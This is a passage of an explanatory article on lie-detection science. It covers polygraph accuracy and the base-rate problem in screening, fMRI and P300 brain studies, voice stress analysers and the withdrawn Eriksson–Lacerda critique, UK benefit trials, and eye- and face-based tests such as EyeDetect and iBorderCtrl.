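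The published averages are well above chance, as supporters say. The Council never disputed this, and the association's figures are broadly in line with its own. But an average from poor studies is weak evidence about real suspects, and adding more studies with the same faults doesn't make it much stronger. According to *Lie Detection*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, people detect lies better with physiological methods than by watching someone's behaviour, but still at rates well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

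### People who try to beat the test

The main accuracy figures apply to people who have not been trained to beat the polygraph, and Gougler and colleagues excluded experiments in which volunteers had such training. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Charles Honts and his colleagues found that examiners were substantially less likely to catch liars who had been trained. According to the National Research Council, this was true of both the comparison question test and the concealed information test. In most of the experiments that measured this, examiners were also poor at noticing that volunteers were doing anything unusual.

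Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers working with mock crimes, so the effect on real examinations could be larger or smaller. Other researchers reported weak effects from some methods. Truthful people who try to influence the result can make themselves look more deceptive. The Council found no research on people with a strong motive and extensive training, who matter most to a security agency. An agency looking for spies therefore has less reason than a police force to trust the published sensitivity.

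### What little is known about screening

Almost all of these studies concern a known event, such as a theft or a mock theft. The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The result corresponded to an accuracy index of 0.81. The examiners asked about things like felony convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, most of which researchers could check against public records or a urine test. More than three-quarters of the applicants lied about at least one of them. But answers to questions about espionage are much harder to check, and hardly any of the people who are asked them are spies.

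In a mock screening experiment, the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute evaluated its Test for Espionage and Sabotage, the format that the Department of Energy later used on its staff. Examiners caught about 85 per cent of the liars and cleared about 78 per cent of the truthful volunteers. But the design made false positives look rarer than they were. Liars were told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so when a flagged person didn't confess, the examiner learned that the person had been truthful. The examiner could then look for another explanation for the reaction, which sometimes led the researchers to drop that person from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to drop the liars the examiners had correctly flagged.

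Other researchers had worse results. In one experiment by Gordon Barland, Honts and Barger (1989), examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty volunteers. In another, examiners caught more of the guilty but had little success in identifying which offences each had committed. Some researchers have reported more success at this, but the failures matter in practice. An examiner who sees a reaction to a question about foreign contacts may press a spy on that subject, hear about an unreported dinner with a foreign colleague, and be satisfied, even though the spy was really lying about passing on documents.

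### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even if screening were as accurate as the best laboratory work, the number of liars in the group would still limit what it could achieve. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, *f* its false positive rate and *b* the base rate. Out of everyone tested, a share *sb* are liars whom the test flags, and a share *f*(1 − *b*) are truthful people whom it flags. The share of flagged people who are lying is therefore:

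*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve in practice. With the cut-off set to catch 80 per cent of the spies, the test also flags 16 per cent of the loyal staff. Here *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.16 and *b* is 0.001, so the formula gives 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.15984), or about 0.5 per cent, meaning that about one flagged employee in 200 is a spy.

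A lenient cut-off spares most of the loyal staff but lets most of the spies through. The table also has the results of the same test for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty:

| People tested | Cut-off | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Lenient | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
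| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 guilty | Suspicious | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 guilty | Lenient | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

With the suspicious cut-off, a flag again multiplies the odds of lying by five. Suspects start at even odds because detectives have already gathered evidence against them. Employees start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises their odds only to 5 to 999. A detective can reasonably treat a failed test as a useful clue, but a security officer who sees the same chart should still think the employee is almost certainly loyal.

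A slightly more accurate polygraph would not help much. For half of the flagged employees to be spies, a test that still caught eight of the ten spies could flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal staff. That is a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent, about 200 times lower than the 16 per cent in the example. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point in 1983. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty, a test that is right 99 per cent of the time will still flag about ten innocent people for each guilty one.

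The results are worse with a less accurate test. If the accuracy index were 0.80, a cut-off that caught eight of the ten spies would flag about 3,600 loyal employees, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

The percentage of correct results can be misleading. With the lenient cut-off, the test is correct for more than 99.5 per cent of employees but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would be correct for 99.9 per cent of them.

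Passing the test doesn't prove much either. An employee who passes with the suspicious cut-off has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 beforehand. With the lenient cut-off, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,250. The National Research Council found that many security officials believed passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. It warned that agencies might therefore relax other precautions and end up less safe than if they had not used the test.

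Nobody knows the true number of spies, but the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure. If 100 of the 10,000 employees were spies, ten times as many as in the example, fewer than 5 per cent of the people flagged at the suspicious cut-off would be spies.

The false positives may also fall more heavily on some groups. In 1,141 examinations given in training classes at the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, examiners flagged truthful African Americans as deceptive significantly more often than truthful white people. A later set of 375 examinations at the institute showed no reliable difference in accuracy, and the National Research Council could not find a research report on the earlier data. The evidence is too limited to show whether the test is biased, but an agency that flags 1,598 loyal employees ought to check whether some groups are overrepresented among them.

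Doctors also screen large groups with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for anyone who is flagged. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up, so investigators would have to examine the lives of 1,606 people to find eight spies. Repeating the polygraph would help only if its mistakes were mostly random, but an employee who reacted because the word "espionage" frightened her would probably react again a month later.

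The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it to screen employees. If agencies used it anyway, the Council said, a failed test alone should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. The Council thought the test might still deter some wrongdoing or prompt admissions, but only if people believed it worked.

Some cases fall between a theft inquiry and the screening of a whole workforce. The National Research Council gave the example of the hundreds of people whom American forces detained in Afghanistan in late 2001, some of whom belonged to al-Qaeda. If one detainee in ten were a member, about 36 per cent of the people the test flagged at the suspicious cut-off would be members. Interrogators could also use a concealed information test, asking about the layout of particular training camps, which few outsiders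 would know.

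## Lie detection from brain scans and brain waves

A frightened innocent person can sweat as much as a liar, so around 2000 several groups of researchers began looking for signs of lying in the brain instead. Most used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and two American companies were soon selling scans to private customers. An older line of research uses scalp electrodes to look for signs of recognition, much as the concealed information test does with skin conductance.

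### The effort of holding back the truth

An fMRI scanner detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, not by recording the firing of brain cells. Active cells use oxygen, and fresh blood flows in to supply them. Every two or three seconds, the scanner measures the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016), a briefing for lawyers, a person's age, blood vessels and medication also affect this signal.

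Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, had worked with children with attention deficit disorder, who seemed to find it harder to hold back the truth. He reasoned that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it, so lying should take extra mental work and the brain regions involved should use more oxygen. In *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception*, Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues (2002) cited earlier research linking lying to changes in brain waves as a reason to look for changes in blood flow too.

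Researchers gave 18 students the five of clubs and told them to hide it in a pocket and deny having it. In the scanner, a computer showed the students one playing card after another and asked whether they had it. They lied about the five of clubs and truthfully said no to every other card.

Volunteers who lie in a scanner are also reading, remembering and pressing buttons, so researchers subtract the signal recorded during truthful answers from the signal recorded during lies. If the signal in one block of tissue rises by 0.5 per cent during a lie and 0.3 per cent during a truthful answer, the difference is 0.2 per cent. The researchers calculate this difference for every block and every volunteer, and keep the blocks where it is reliably above zero across the group. *Brain activity during simulated deception* reported more activity during lies in several regions, including the anterior cingulate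 cortex, which helps people monitor their own errors. It concluded that holding back the truth may be a basic part of lying. HealthDay's *There's No Denying It* (2001) said the findings "could put the lie detector machine out of business".

The students lied only about the five of clubs, which was also the only card that mattered to them. A brain region that responds to anything significant would therefore look like a region for lying. Similarly, volunteers in the 1967 card experiment had a sweat response to their chosen card even when they told the truth about it. Langleben's group later found evidence of this problem in the 2008 experiment. According to the MacArthur network, the volunteers' brains responded whenever the target item appeared, whether or not they were lying about it.

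### From a group average to one person's answer

In *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005) tried to remove the difference in significance between the card a person lied about and the card he told the truth about. They gave each of 26 male students $20 and two cards, the five of clubs and the seven of spades. They told him to deny having one card and admit having the other, and said he could keep the money only if he concealed which card he was lying about. During a 14-minute scan he saw each of his two cards 24 times, mixed in with others he didn't have.

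When the researchers compared the lies with answers about an unimportant card, they found extra activity in much the same regions as before. When they compared the lies with truthful answers about the other hidden card, the extra activity almost disappeared. By their usual statistical standard, no region was more active during lies, and several were more active during truthful answers. The students also took longer to admit having a card (806 milliseconds) than to deny it (717 milliseconds).

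These results fit poorly with the theory that lying takes extra effort, and Langleben and colleagues accepted that truth is not always the default response. They still thought lying was the more complex activity, partly because the regions linked to it were further forward in the brain, in areas people use to select and inhibit responses. But people use the same areas for many other tasks, so activity there is weak evidence of what a person is doing.

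A lie detector has to judge individuals, which a group average can't do. The researchers therefore chose 19 brain regions that had differed between conditions and measured the signal in each for every answer about the two cards. They then fitted a formula that turned these measurements into a probability that the answer was a lie. It classified 78 per cent of the answers correctly, missing about 24 per cent of the lies and misjudging about 20 per cent of the truths. Its accuracy index was 0.85, close to the National Research Council's median of 0.86 for laboratory polygraph tests.

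The researchers had chosen the regions and fitted the formula using the same students, which can make a method look better than it is. They therefore tested it on four new volunteers. It was right for 76.5 per cent of their answers, though it caught only 69 per cent of the lies. In *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (2005), accuracy fell when the software was tested on new people. It had learned patterns across the brain from 22 people and separated 99 per cent of their true and false answers, but it was right 88 per cent of the time with people it had not learned from.

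Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, used a mock theft. Each volunteer took a ring or a watch from a drawer, hid it in a locker and then denied taking either, so one denial was true and the other false. Across three experiments of this kind, accuracy in identifying the stolen object ranged from 71 to 90 per cent, where guessing would be right half the time. But volunteers have richer memories of the object they handled, and the MacArthur network asked how much of the difference in brain activity came from memory rather than deception. Because every volunteer had stolen something, the experiments also could not show how often an innocent person would look guilty.

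### The scanner against the polygraph

Langleben's group later tested the same people with both polygraph and fMRI. They asked 28 volunteers to write down a number from 3 to 8, hide the note in a pocket and deny having written any number. This is close to the demonstration that polygraph examiners use to impress suspects, except that here the examiners didn't know the answer. Each volunteer had a polygraph test and an fMRI scan two hours apart, in either order. Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, then tried to identify the number from the charts. Three neuroscientists who had never worked on deception received 15 minutes of training and tried to identify it from the scans.

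Guessing would find the number one time in six. The polygraph examiners found it 68 to 71 per cent of the time, and the neuroscientists 86 to 89 per cent. The two methods also made different mistakes. In 17 cases, at least two of the three experts on each side agreed and both sides chose the same number, which was correct every time. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

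This is the fairest comparison of the two methods on the same people, but it can't show which would work better in a police station. Every volunteer lied, so the researchers couldn't measure how often either method would wrongly identify a truthful person as lying. The volunteers also had little reason to fear being caught, which may have reduced the polygraph's accuracy more than the scanner's.

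### Whether obedient volunteers are lying

In most of these experiments, researchers told volunteers when to lie and what to lie about. A student who denies having a card because a scientist asked him to isn't trying to deceive anyone, at least not in the way a swindler is. He may just be following a slightly complicated instruction. The MacArthur network called this the most fundamental question scientists raise about the research, and many scientists worry that such experiments provide no evidence about real lies.

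Langleben and colleagues acknowledged that their volunteers couldn't freely choose when to lie, though each student could choose which card to lie about. They expected a more realistic task with higher stakes to produce larger differences, which would make their 78 per cent a low estimate. This conjecture is reasonable, but, as with the polygraph, higher stakes might also change truthful people's reactions.

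Other researchers found ways to let people lie of their own accord. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton asked volunteers in a scanner to predict computerised coin tosses for money, telling them the study was about paranormal abilities. In some rounds the volunteers themselves reported whether they had guessed correctly. The researchers could not tell whether a particular claim was false, but people who reported far more wins than expected by chance were almost certainly cheating.

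The cheats had more activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when they chose to lie. They had even more when they could have lied but reported a loss instead. The honest volunteers showed no significant change when they told the truth. The extra activity during the cheats' honest reports may have come from resisting temptation, or from considering a lie and deciding against it. Either way, a detector that treated prefrontal activity as a sign of lying would have rated the cheats' honest reports as more likely to be lies than their actual lies.

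People's beliefs about a lie detector can also change how their brains respond when they lie. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, an fMRI study of a mock theft, lying increased activity in two regions connected with memory and social information when volunteers thought a lie detector was switched on, but not when they thought it was off.

### A deception detector that also finds selfishness

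Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, let volunteers choose whether to lie and directly tested what a classifier had learned. They scanned 40 volunteers at Peking University and analysed 33, leaving out seven who made nearly the same choice every time. On each trial, the volunteer saw two ways of dividing money with a partner. One might give the volunteer $10 and the partner $7, and the other the reverse. The partner couldn't see the amounts and had to choose an option based on a message from the volunteer.

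In the deception task, the possible messages were "Option A will earn you more money than B" and the opposite, so a volunteer who wanted the larger share had to lie. In the control task, the messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so a volunteer could be just as selfish without saying anything false. Volunteers recommended the selfish option 54.6 per cent of the time when it required a lie and 61.9 per cent when it didn't, so some were evidently reluctant to lie.

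The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from the deception task and tested it on people whose data it had not been trained on. Given one averaged image of a person's brain activity while lying and another while answering truthfully, it identified which was which for 26 of the 33 volunteers. It did much worse on single choices, with an accuracy index of 0.566.

They then applied the same classifier to the control task, in which nobody had lied. It separated selfish from generous choices for 23 of the 33 volunteers, with an index of 0.554 for single choices, and neither result was significantly worse than its performance on lies. It did no better than chance at separating lies from choices that were merely selfish. Without the control task, a company could have advertised the classifier as a lie detector with 79 per cent accuracy.

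Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the selfishness from the classifier. It gives each block of the brain a weight and adds up the weighted activity to produce a score. Call the list of weights **b**. From the control task the researchers calculated a second list, **C**, which records how strongly activity in each block goes with selfish choices. If the two lists point in a similar direction, selfish choices will get high scores. The correction subtracts the part of **b** that lies along **C**:

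**b**′ = **b** − λ × (**C·b** ÷ **C·C**) × **C**

**C·b** means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and λ sets how much to subtract. Suppose there are two blocks with weights of 3 and 1, and activity in both is equally associated with selfishness, so **C** is 1 and 1. Then **C·b** is 4 and **C·C** is 2, and with λ at 1 the new weights are 1 and −1. A selfish choice that raises activity equally in both blocks now adds nothing to the score, but a lie that raises activity mainly in the first block still increases it. The researchers adjusted λ until the classifier no longer responded to selfishness in people left out of the training.

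The corrected classifier still detected lies about as well as before, with an index of 0.560. It could also distinguish lies from selfish choices, which classifiers corrected by three other methods could not, but its index for this was 0.533, barely better than guessing. After the correction, some areas, including part of the visual cortex, no longer predicted lies. Others, such as the superior frontal gyrus, still predicted them, though less well, so there may be a weak signal connected with deception itself.

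This kind of correction removes only what the control task includes. Lee and colleagues pointed out that the remaining signal might come from weighing whether a message is true, which volunteers had to do only in the deception task. An honest witness choosing her words carefully also weighs whether they are true. The researchers had also supplied the messages, whereas real liars make up their own.

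### Uncooperative subjects and practised liars

A suspect who wants to pass has reason to interfere with the scan. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that they could detect deception with 100 per cent accuracy when volunteers cooperated, but with only 33 per cent accuracy when volunteers used deliberate countermeasures during the same task. In a 2015 study, volunteers managed to hide or feign memory of faces. Few researchers have studied countermeasures, so nobody knows how often a real suspect would succeed.

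If lying is detectable because it takes effort, people who lie often may be harder to catch even if they don't interfere with the test. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* tracked blood oxygen in 32 young adults with infrared light instead of a magnetic scanner, and could identify infrequent liars but not frequent ones. Someone who has repeated a false alibi for two years may also recite it with little effort, whereas most study volunteers are healthy young adults lying about something that happened an hour earlier.

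Even for cooperative people, the measurements are not very stable. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* cites an average test-retest reliability of 0.397 for fMRI tasks in general, where 1 would mean that repeated scans gave consistent results. Researchers can still find a difference by averaging over a group, but a verdict on one person depends on that person's scan.

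### No Lie MRI and Cephos

Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, sold brain-scan lie detection while researchers were still arguing about it. No Lie MRI, in San Diego, had a licence to use Langleben's method. Cephos's chief executive was Steven Laken, one of Kozel's co-authors on the 2005 ring-and-watch study. Its best-known subject was Lorne Semrau, a defendant in a federal fraud case.

The companies were also involved in the research. No Lie MRI helped to pay for the comparison with the polygraph and gave an unrestricted grant towards the work of Hakun et al. (2008), the experiment in which volunteers' brains responded to the target item whether or not they were lying. The funding evidently did not stop researchers from publishing this unfavourable result. But the comparison with the polygraph, which favoured the scanner, still needs to be repeated by researchers with no connection to a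 company.

In *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013) challenged the argument that computer analysis makes scan results more objective than an examiner's opinion. They argued that people write the software and choose its settings, so outsiders should be able to inspect it. They also noted that nearly every article on the method's potential had a section on unresolved problems. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* observed that these problems had not kept the companies out of the market.

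Scientists who reported the best results were often more cautious than the companies that used those results to sell scans. According to the MacArthur network, most scientists, including many who had detected lies accurately in the laboratory, agreed that the method needed more and different research before it was ready for court. Langleben's group found that the scanner beat the polygraph, but wrote that only clinical trials could establish its value as a forensic tool. These trials would include truthful people and give the volunteers something real to lose. Companies were selling scans before the method had been through such trials.

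### Brain waves and recognition

Brain-wave research on deception is older than the fMRI work. Electrodes on the scalp measure the combined voltage of many brain cells from one millisecond to the next, but they locate the activity much less precisely than a scanner does. The best-known signal for detecting concealed knowledge is the P300, a rise in voltage that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful.

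An examiner who knows that a thief took a ring can show a suspect the word "ring" on a screen among words for other jewellery, and check whether it produces a larger P300 than the rest. The examiner has to show each word many times, because a single response is lost in the brain's other electrical activity. Averaging the responses divides the random variation by the square root of the number of showings. If the response is 5 microvolts and the background varies by 20, one showing gives almost no information, but averaging 64 showings reduces the variation to 2.5.

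The P300 is a sign of recognition rather than lying, and it would appear even if the suspect stayed silent. The test therefore has the same main strength and weakness as the concealed information test. An innocent person's fear does not count against them, but the test requires details that only the culprit would know.

Lawrence Farwell, an American researcher who helped to develop P300 tests, marketed his version as "brain fingerprinting" and claimed that it was almost never wrong. Lawyers have offered it as evidence in American courts. Other brain-wave researchers objected that his published tests covered few people and that almost no independent researchers had repeated them. Establishing a very low error rate takes many tests, since even 100 correct results in a row would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent. The name is also misleading, because a P300 can show at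 most that someone recognises a piece of information, whereas a fingerprint can show that they touched an object.

Volunteers can also defeat these tests. Langleben and colleagues mentioned a 2004 brain-wave experiment in which countermeasures worked against a task similar to theirs.

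## Lie detection from voice, eyes and face

Voice analysis needs only a microphone, so its users can test someone over the telephone or from a recording. Unlike a brain scan, it doesn't require a large magnet and a person willing to lie still inside it. Police forces, insurers and a British government department bought voice-analysis systems. The makers of eye and face tests offered similar convenience, using a camera.

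### A tremor in the throat

In 1971 the British physiologist Olof Lippold described a faint tremor, about ten beats a second, in muscles under steady tension. The makers of voice stress analysers claim that throat muscles tremble in the same way and that the stress of lying alters the tremor. The best-known product is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which a company called the National Institute for Truth Verification has sold since 1988.

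The CVSA filters a recorded answer and draws its shape on a screen. An upside-down V is supposed to mean a truthful answer, and a flattened top a deceptive one. The questioning resembles a directed-lie polygraph test, in which the examiner tells the subject to lie about something harmless, such as whether they have ever broken the speed limit. Training takes six days.

In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (2007), the Swedish phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda checked the research that the sellers cited. They found that Lippold's group had studied muscles that move the body, mostly in the legs, arms and fingers, and had never mentioned lie detection. One seller credited a 1970 paper with discovering the tremor in the human voice, but the paper was about the middle finger of the left hand.

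Only one experiment had looked for the tremor directly in the larynx. In 1981 Shipp and Izdebski put wire electrodes into two larynx muscles of one young man and recorded him holding a vowel. They found no peak of activity between 1 and 20 cycles a second, although the same method found a clear peak at 9 in his biceps. One volunteer is too few to settle whether the tremor exists, and Eriksson and Lacerda allowed that there might be one at some other frequency. But one cycle of a ten-a-second tremor takes 100 milliseconds, longer than most speech sounds, so it would be hard to detect in a single "no".

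Haddad and colleagues (2002) tested a rival analyser with artificial tones instead of human voices. The tones had known tremors of 1 to 25 Hz, but the analyser's stress reading hardly changed. The device was responding to changes in the sound's energy between 20 and 40 Hz, well outside the range its makers advertised.

### Thorns and plateaus

Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), from the Israeli company Nemesysco, is based on a different theory. The company claimed that every event in the brain leaves traces in speech, and that its software could sort them into stress, excitement, deception and other states. The software gives users readings for several of these states as well as a verdict.

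Eriksson and Lacerda worked out what the software does from the program code in Nemesysco's patent. A computer stores sound as a series of numbers, each recording the height of the sound wave at one instant. The program looks for two patterns in these numbers. A "thorn" is a number higher or lower than both its neighbours, and a "plateau" is a run of nearly equal numbers. In the series 2, 6, 3, 3, 3, 5, the 6 is a thorn and the three 3s form a plateau. The program counts both patterns while the person talks about something neutral, then compares the counts with those from the answers under test.

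The measurements and the states they supposedly reveal have no obvious connection:

| What the program calculates | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| Average number of thorns | Emotional stress |
| Average number of plateaus | Cognitive stress |
| Variation in plateau length | Global stress |
| Average plateau length | Thinking level |

Another formula produces a lie score. In the patent, 100 means truthful, 55 means sarcasm or humour, 150 means inaccuracy or exaggeration, and anything above 170 means untruthful. Eriksson and Lacerda found no reason in the patent for these ranges. The counts also depend on how the computer digitises the sound, so the same sentence recorded with different settings would give different results.

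Researchers wrote their own simulation of a lie-detection program and ran it on an interview with a Swedish politician. It reported untruthfulness and low stress. When they changed which label went with which measurement, it reported truthfulness and high stress, which was just as believable. They compared the output to a horoscope.

The obvious objection is that they examined a patent and not the product on sale. They replied that Nemesysco's own literature referred customers to the patent, and that the sellers' technical correspondence with another research group matched it. This reasonably suggests that the product follows the patent, though running the actual software, as other researchers had done, would have been stronger evidence.

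### Testing the analysers in a jail

Earlier laboratory tests had not shown voice analysers to be useful, but their defenders could argue that volunteers with nothing to lose feel no stress. In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) therefore studied people with a reason to lie. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, funded the study. The researchers interviewed 319 men in the Oklahoma County jail within a day of their arrest, asking about marijuana use in the previous 30 days and cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the previous 72 hours, and then tested their urine.

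The researchers took the sellers' training courses, and both sellers approved the questions. On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15 per cent of the lies and 8.5 per cent of the truthful answers. LVA flagged 21 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of truthful answers. The CVSA flagged 8 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of truthful answers, slightly worse than chance.

The sellers' own examiners also read the output, which tests the excuse that the researchers didn't know how to use it. Pooling the answers about all five drugs gives these results:

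| Program and reader | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, researchers | 16 of 81 | 78 of 763 |
| CVSA, seller's examiner | 7 of 36 | 102 of 379 |
| LVA, researchers | 10 of 67 | 32 of 667 |
| LVA, sellers' examiners | 3 of 68 | 45 of 668 |

The sellers' examiners flagged a larger share of the truthful answers than of the lies. The CVSA examiner declined to judge about half of the recordings because of a technical fault. The researchers did better, flagging lies two or three times as often as truths, but they had sat in the room with the men, and their impressions may have helped. Damphousse and colleagues had expected correlations above 0.80 between the sellers' examiners' readings and the researchers', but found 0.11 to 0.52.

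The researchers using the CVSA classified 83 per cent of answers correctly, but they would have reached about 90 per cent by believing every man. Few of the men lied, perhaps partly because the researchers had told them a computer would detect lies. Only 14 per cent of the drug users denied all use, compared with 40 per cent in an earlier survey at the same jail without the machine. Damphousse's summary for the National Institute of Justice, *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), put the accuracy of both programs at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. By then, according to its maker, more than 1,400 American police agencies were using the CVSA. At roughly $11,500 each for equipment and training, they had spent over $16 million.

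Later work on LVA was also unfavorable. Discover's *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"* cited a 2013 study by Horvath and colleagues, who tested LVA on recordings of police questioning.

The best evidence for LVA comes from studies of its raw measurements rather than its verdicts. In 2009 Elkins found that the built-in deception classifier performed at chance, but that three of the measurements differed between lies and truths. An American defence study in 2003 also fitted formulas to the raw output. But its researchers chose the formulas after seeing the answers, needed a different one for each style of questioning, and warned that they hadn't tested them on new data. With enough measurements, some will match the lies in any one experiment by luck.

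Sales continued despite poor results. Criminal Legal News' *Guilty Voice* reported that California's prison service used the CVSA for years to judge prisoners' truthfulness. In one case, officials dismissed a prisoner's grievance after an examiner found signs of deceit in his voice.

### The withdrawn article

Eriksson and Lacerda's article appeared in a small academic journal in December 2007. A year later the publisher removed it from its website. The publisher said in a note that Nemesysco and its founder had complained that the article was highly defamatory and inaccurate. The publisher accepted that the journal should have invited them to comment before publication, and agreed to print a letter with their objections. In the note, the publisher did not identify any error in the article's technical analysis.

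The complaint came with a legal threat, according to Vetenskap & Allmänhet's *Swedish researchers silenced by English law* (2010). The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009) reported that Nemesysco also wrote to the two researchers, warning that it might sue them for libel if they kept writing on the subject. Lacerda said he had expected a rebuttal "in the academic literature, not in court".

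The company had a fair complaint about the journal's procedure, and the article's language was harsh for a scientific paper. But withdrawing the article made criticism of the product harder to find while public bodies were deciding whether to buy it. Copies soon circulated online, and the dispute brought the article more readers.

### Listening to benefit claimants

One of those public bodies, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, tried LVA on people claiming welfare benefits. The software, used under the name "voice risk analysis", monitored telephone calls while staff worked through a script. Claimants it rated low risk got their money with fewer checks, and those it rated high risk had to produce more documents or accept a home visit. Staff excluded some people beforehand, including those who spoke English as a second language.

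Vaux (2008), in *Voice risk analysis makes claiming benefits more stressful*, noted that the insurers Esure and Halifax already used voice risk analysis (VRA). The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.16 million on VRA trials covering 45,000 calls. The department judged VRA a success in five of 23 pilots, while ten gave what it called weak positive results and eight gave no positive results. Its *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) stated that the department "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently" and did not use it.

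The Ministry of Truth blog post *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities* gave more detail, using trial data its author had obtained under freedom of information law. Officials found a problem with the claims of 51 per cent of the high-risk claimants they checked, and about 22 per cent of the low-risk claimants they checked for comparison. The high-risk claimants were more than twice as likely to have a faulty claim, which at first sight suggests the software was detecting something.

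There are reasons to doubt this. In the second phase, officials investigated 1,634 high-risk claimants but left another 1,390 unchecked, many of them, according to staff, because they were plainly genuine. If all the unchecked claims were genuine and 51 per cent of the checked ones were faulty, the share of faulty claims among all high-risk claimants would be about 28 per cent, not far above the rate among low-risk claimants. The results also varied widely between pilots. In the best pilot, more than 90 per cent of the high-risk claimants checked had faulty claims, and in the worst, between 10 and 15 per cent did. Personnel Today's *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants* put the figure at 37 per cent in a Nottingham job centre.

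The trial also did not test the software separately from the people using it. An experienced official with a good script can often tell when a claim sounds wrong. The department commissioned Adams, Oldfield and colleagues to ask staff and claimants about the pilots, and its evaluation concluded that the scripting and training had worked. The department did not include the science behind the software in the trial, so it spent more than £2 million without finding out whether the voice analysis added anything to the phone call. A faulty claim also does not prove that the claimant lied, since they may have misunderstood the rules on savings.

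Councils had reason to advertise good results, and some of their figures fell when checked. Harrow, in London, claimed savings of £420,000 in 2008. It had assumed that 132 people who refused to finish the interview were cheats, and that 500 more who reported a change in circumstances would otherwise have cheated. By March 2009 the figure was £110,000. After the national trial failed, another London council, Southwark, used the system to check council tax discounts and announced that it had caught nearly 4,000 fraudsters in four months. Capita, an outsourcing company, held the rights to sell the software to British public bodies and could still offer it to others.

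### Reading the eyes

EyeDetect, a test from the Utah company Converus, measures mental effort. A person sits at a screen and marks written statements true or false while an infrared camera records pupil width, blinks, and how the eyes move along each line. Pupils widen slightly when people concentrate, and the developers expect liars to work harder on statements about what they are hiding. Software compares the person's responses to these statements with their responses to statements on another subject and produces a score, so no examiner has to interpret a chart.

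John Kircher, who also studied the accuracy of laboratory polygraph tests, helped develop the method at the University of Utah. The company claims about 86 per cent accuracy, similar to the figures polygraph examiners quote. Most of the supporting experiments come from the developers and their collaborators, and many use mock crimes, so they share the weaknesses of polygraph research. They also lack its long record of outside review, and there are few independent replications.

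Converus sells the test largely for screening, including to police forces checking recruits and to employers in countries where the law allows it. United States law mostly does not. If one applicant in 20 is lying, about three in four of the people the test flags will have told the truth, even if the claimed accuracy holds for both liars and truthful people. Automated scoring removes the examiner's bias but does not solve this problem. An honest applicant may also read slowly or pause over an ambiguous statement for reasons unrelated to lying.

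### A virtual border guard

Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University built Silent Talker to detect lies from people's faces. Its neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, track many small movements of the eyes, head and face in a video and combine them into a deception score. The developers relied on the software to find a combination of movements that indicates lying, and did not claim that any single movement does. This makes it difficult for anyone else to say what the software is responding to.

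The method became part of iBorderCtrl, a border-control research project that the European Union funded with about €4.5 million from 2016 to 2019. Trials were planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A traveller would sit at a webcam before the trip and answer an animated border guard's questions about luggage and plans. The software would score the answers and pass the result to human guards, who could question the traveller more closely.

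In the developers' early test of 32 people, some of whom they had told to lie, the software was right about three-quarters of the time. If it judged 24 of the 32 correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 87 per cent. At the reported rate, it would wrongly flag about 250 of every 1,000 honest travellers, and nearly everyone at a border is honest. The test was also too small to show whether the software works equally well on people of different ages and ethnic groups.

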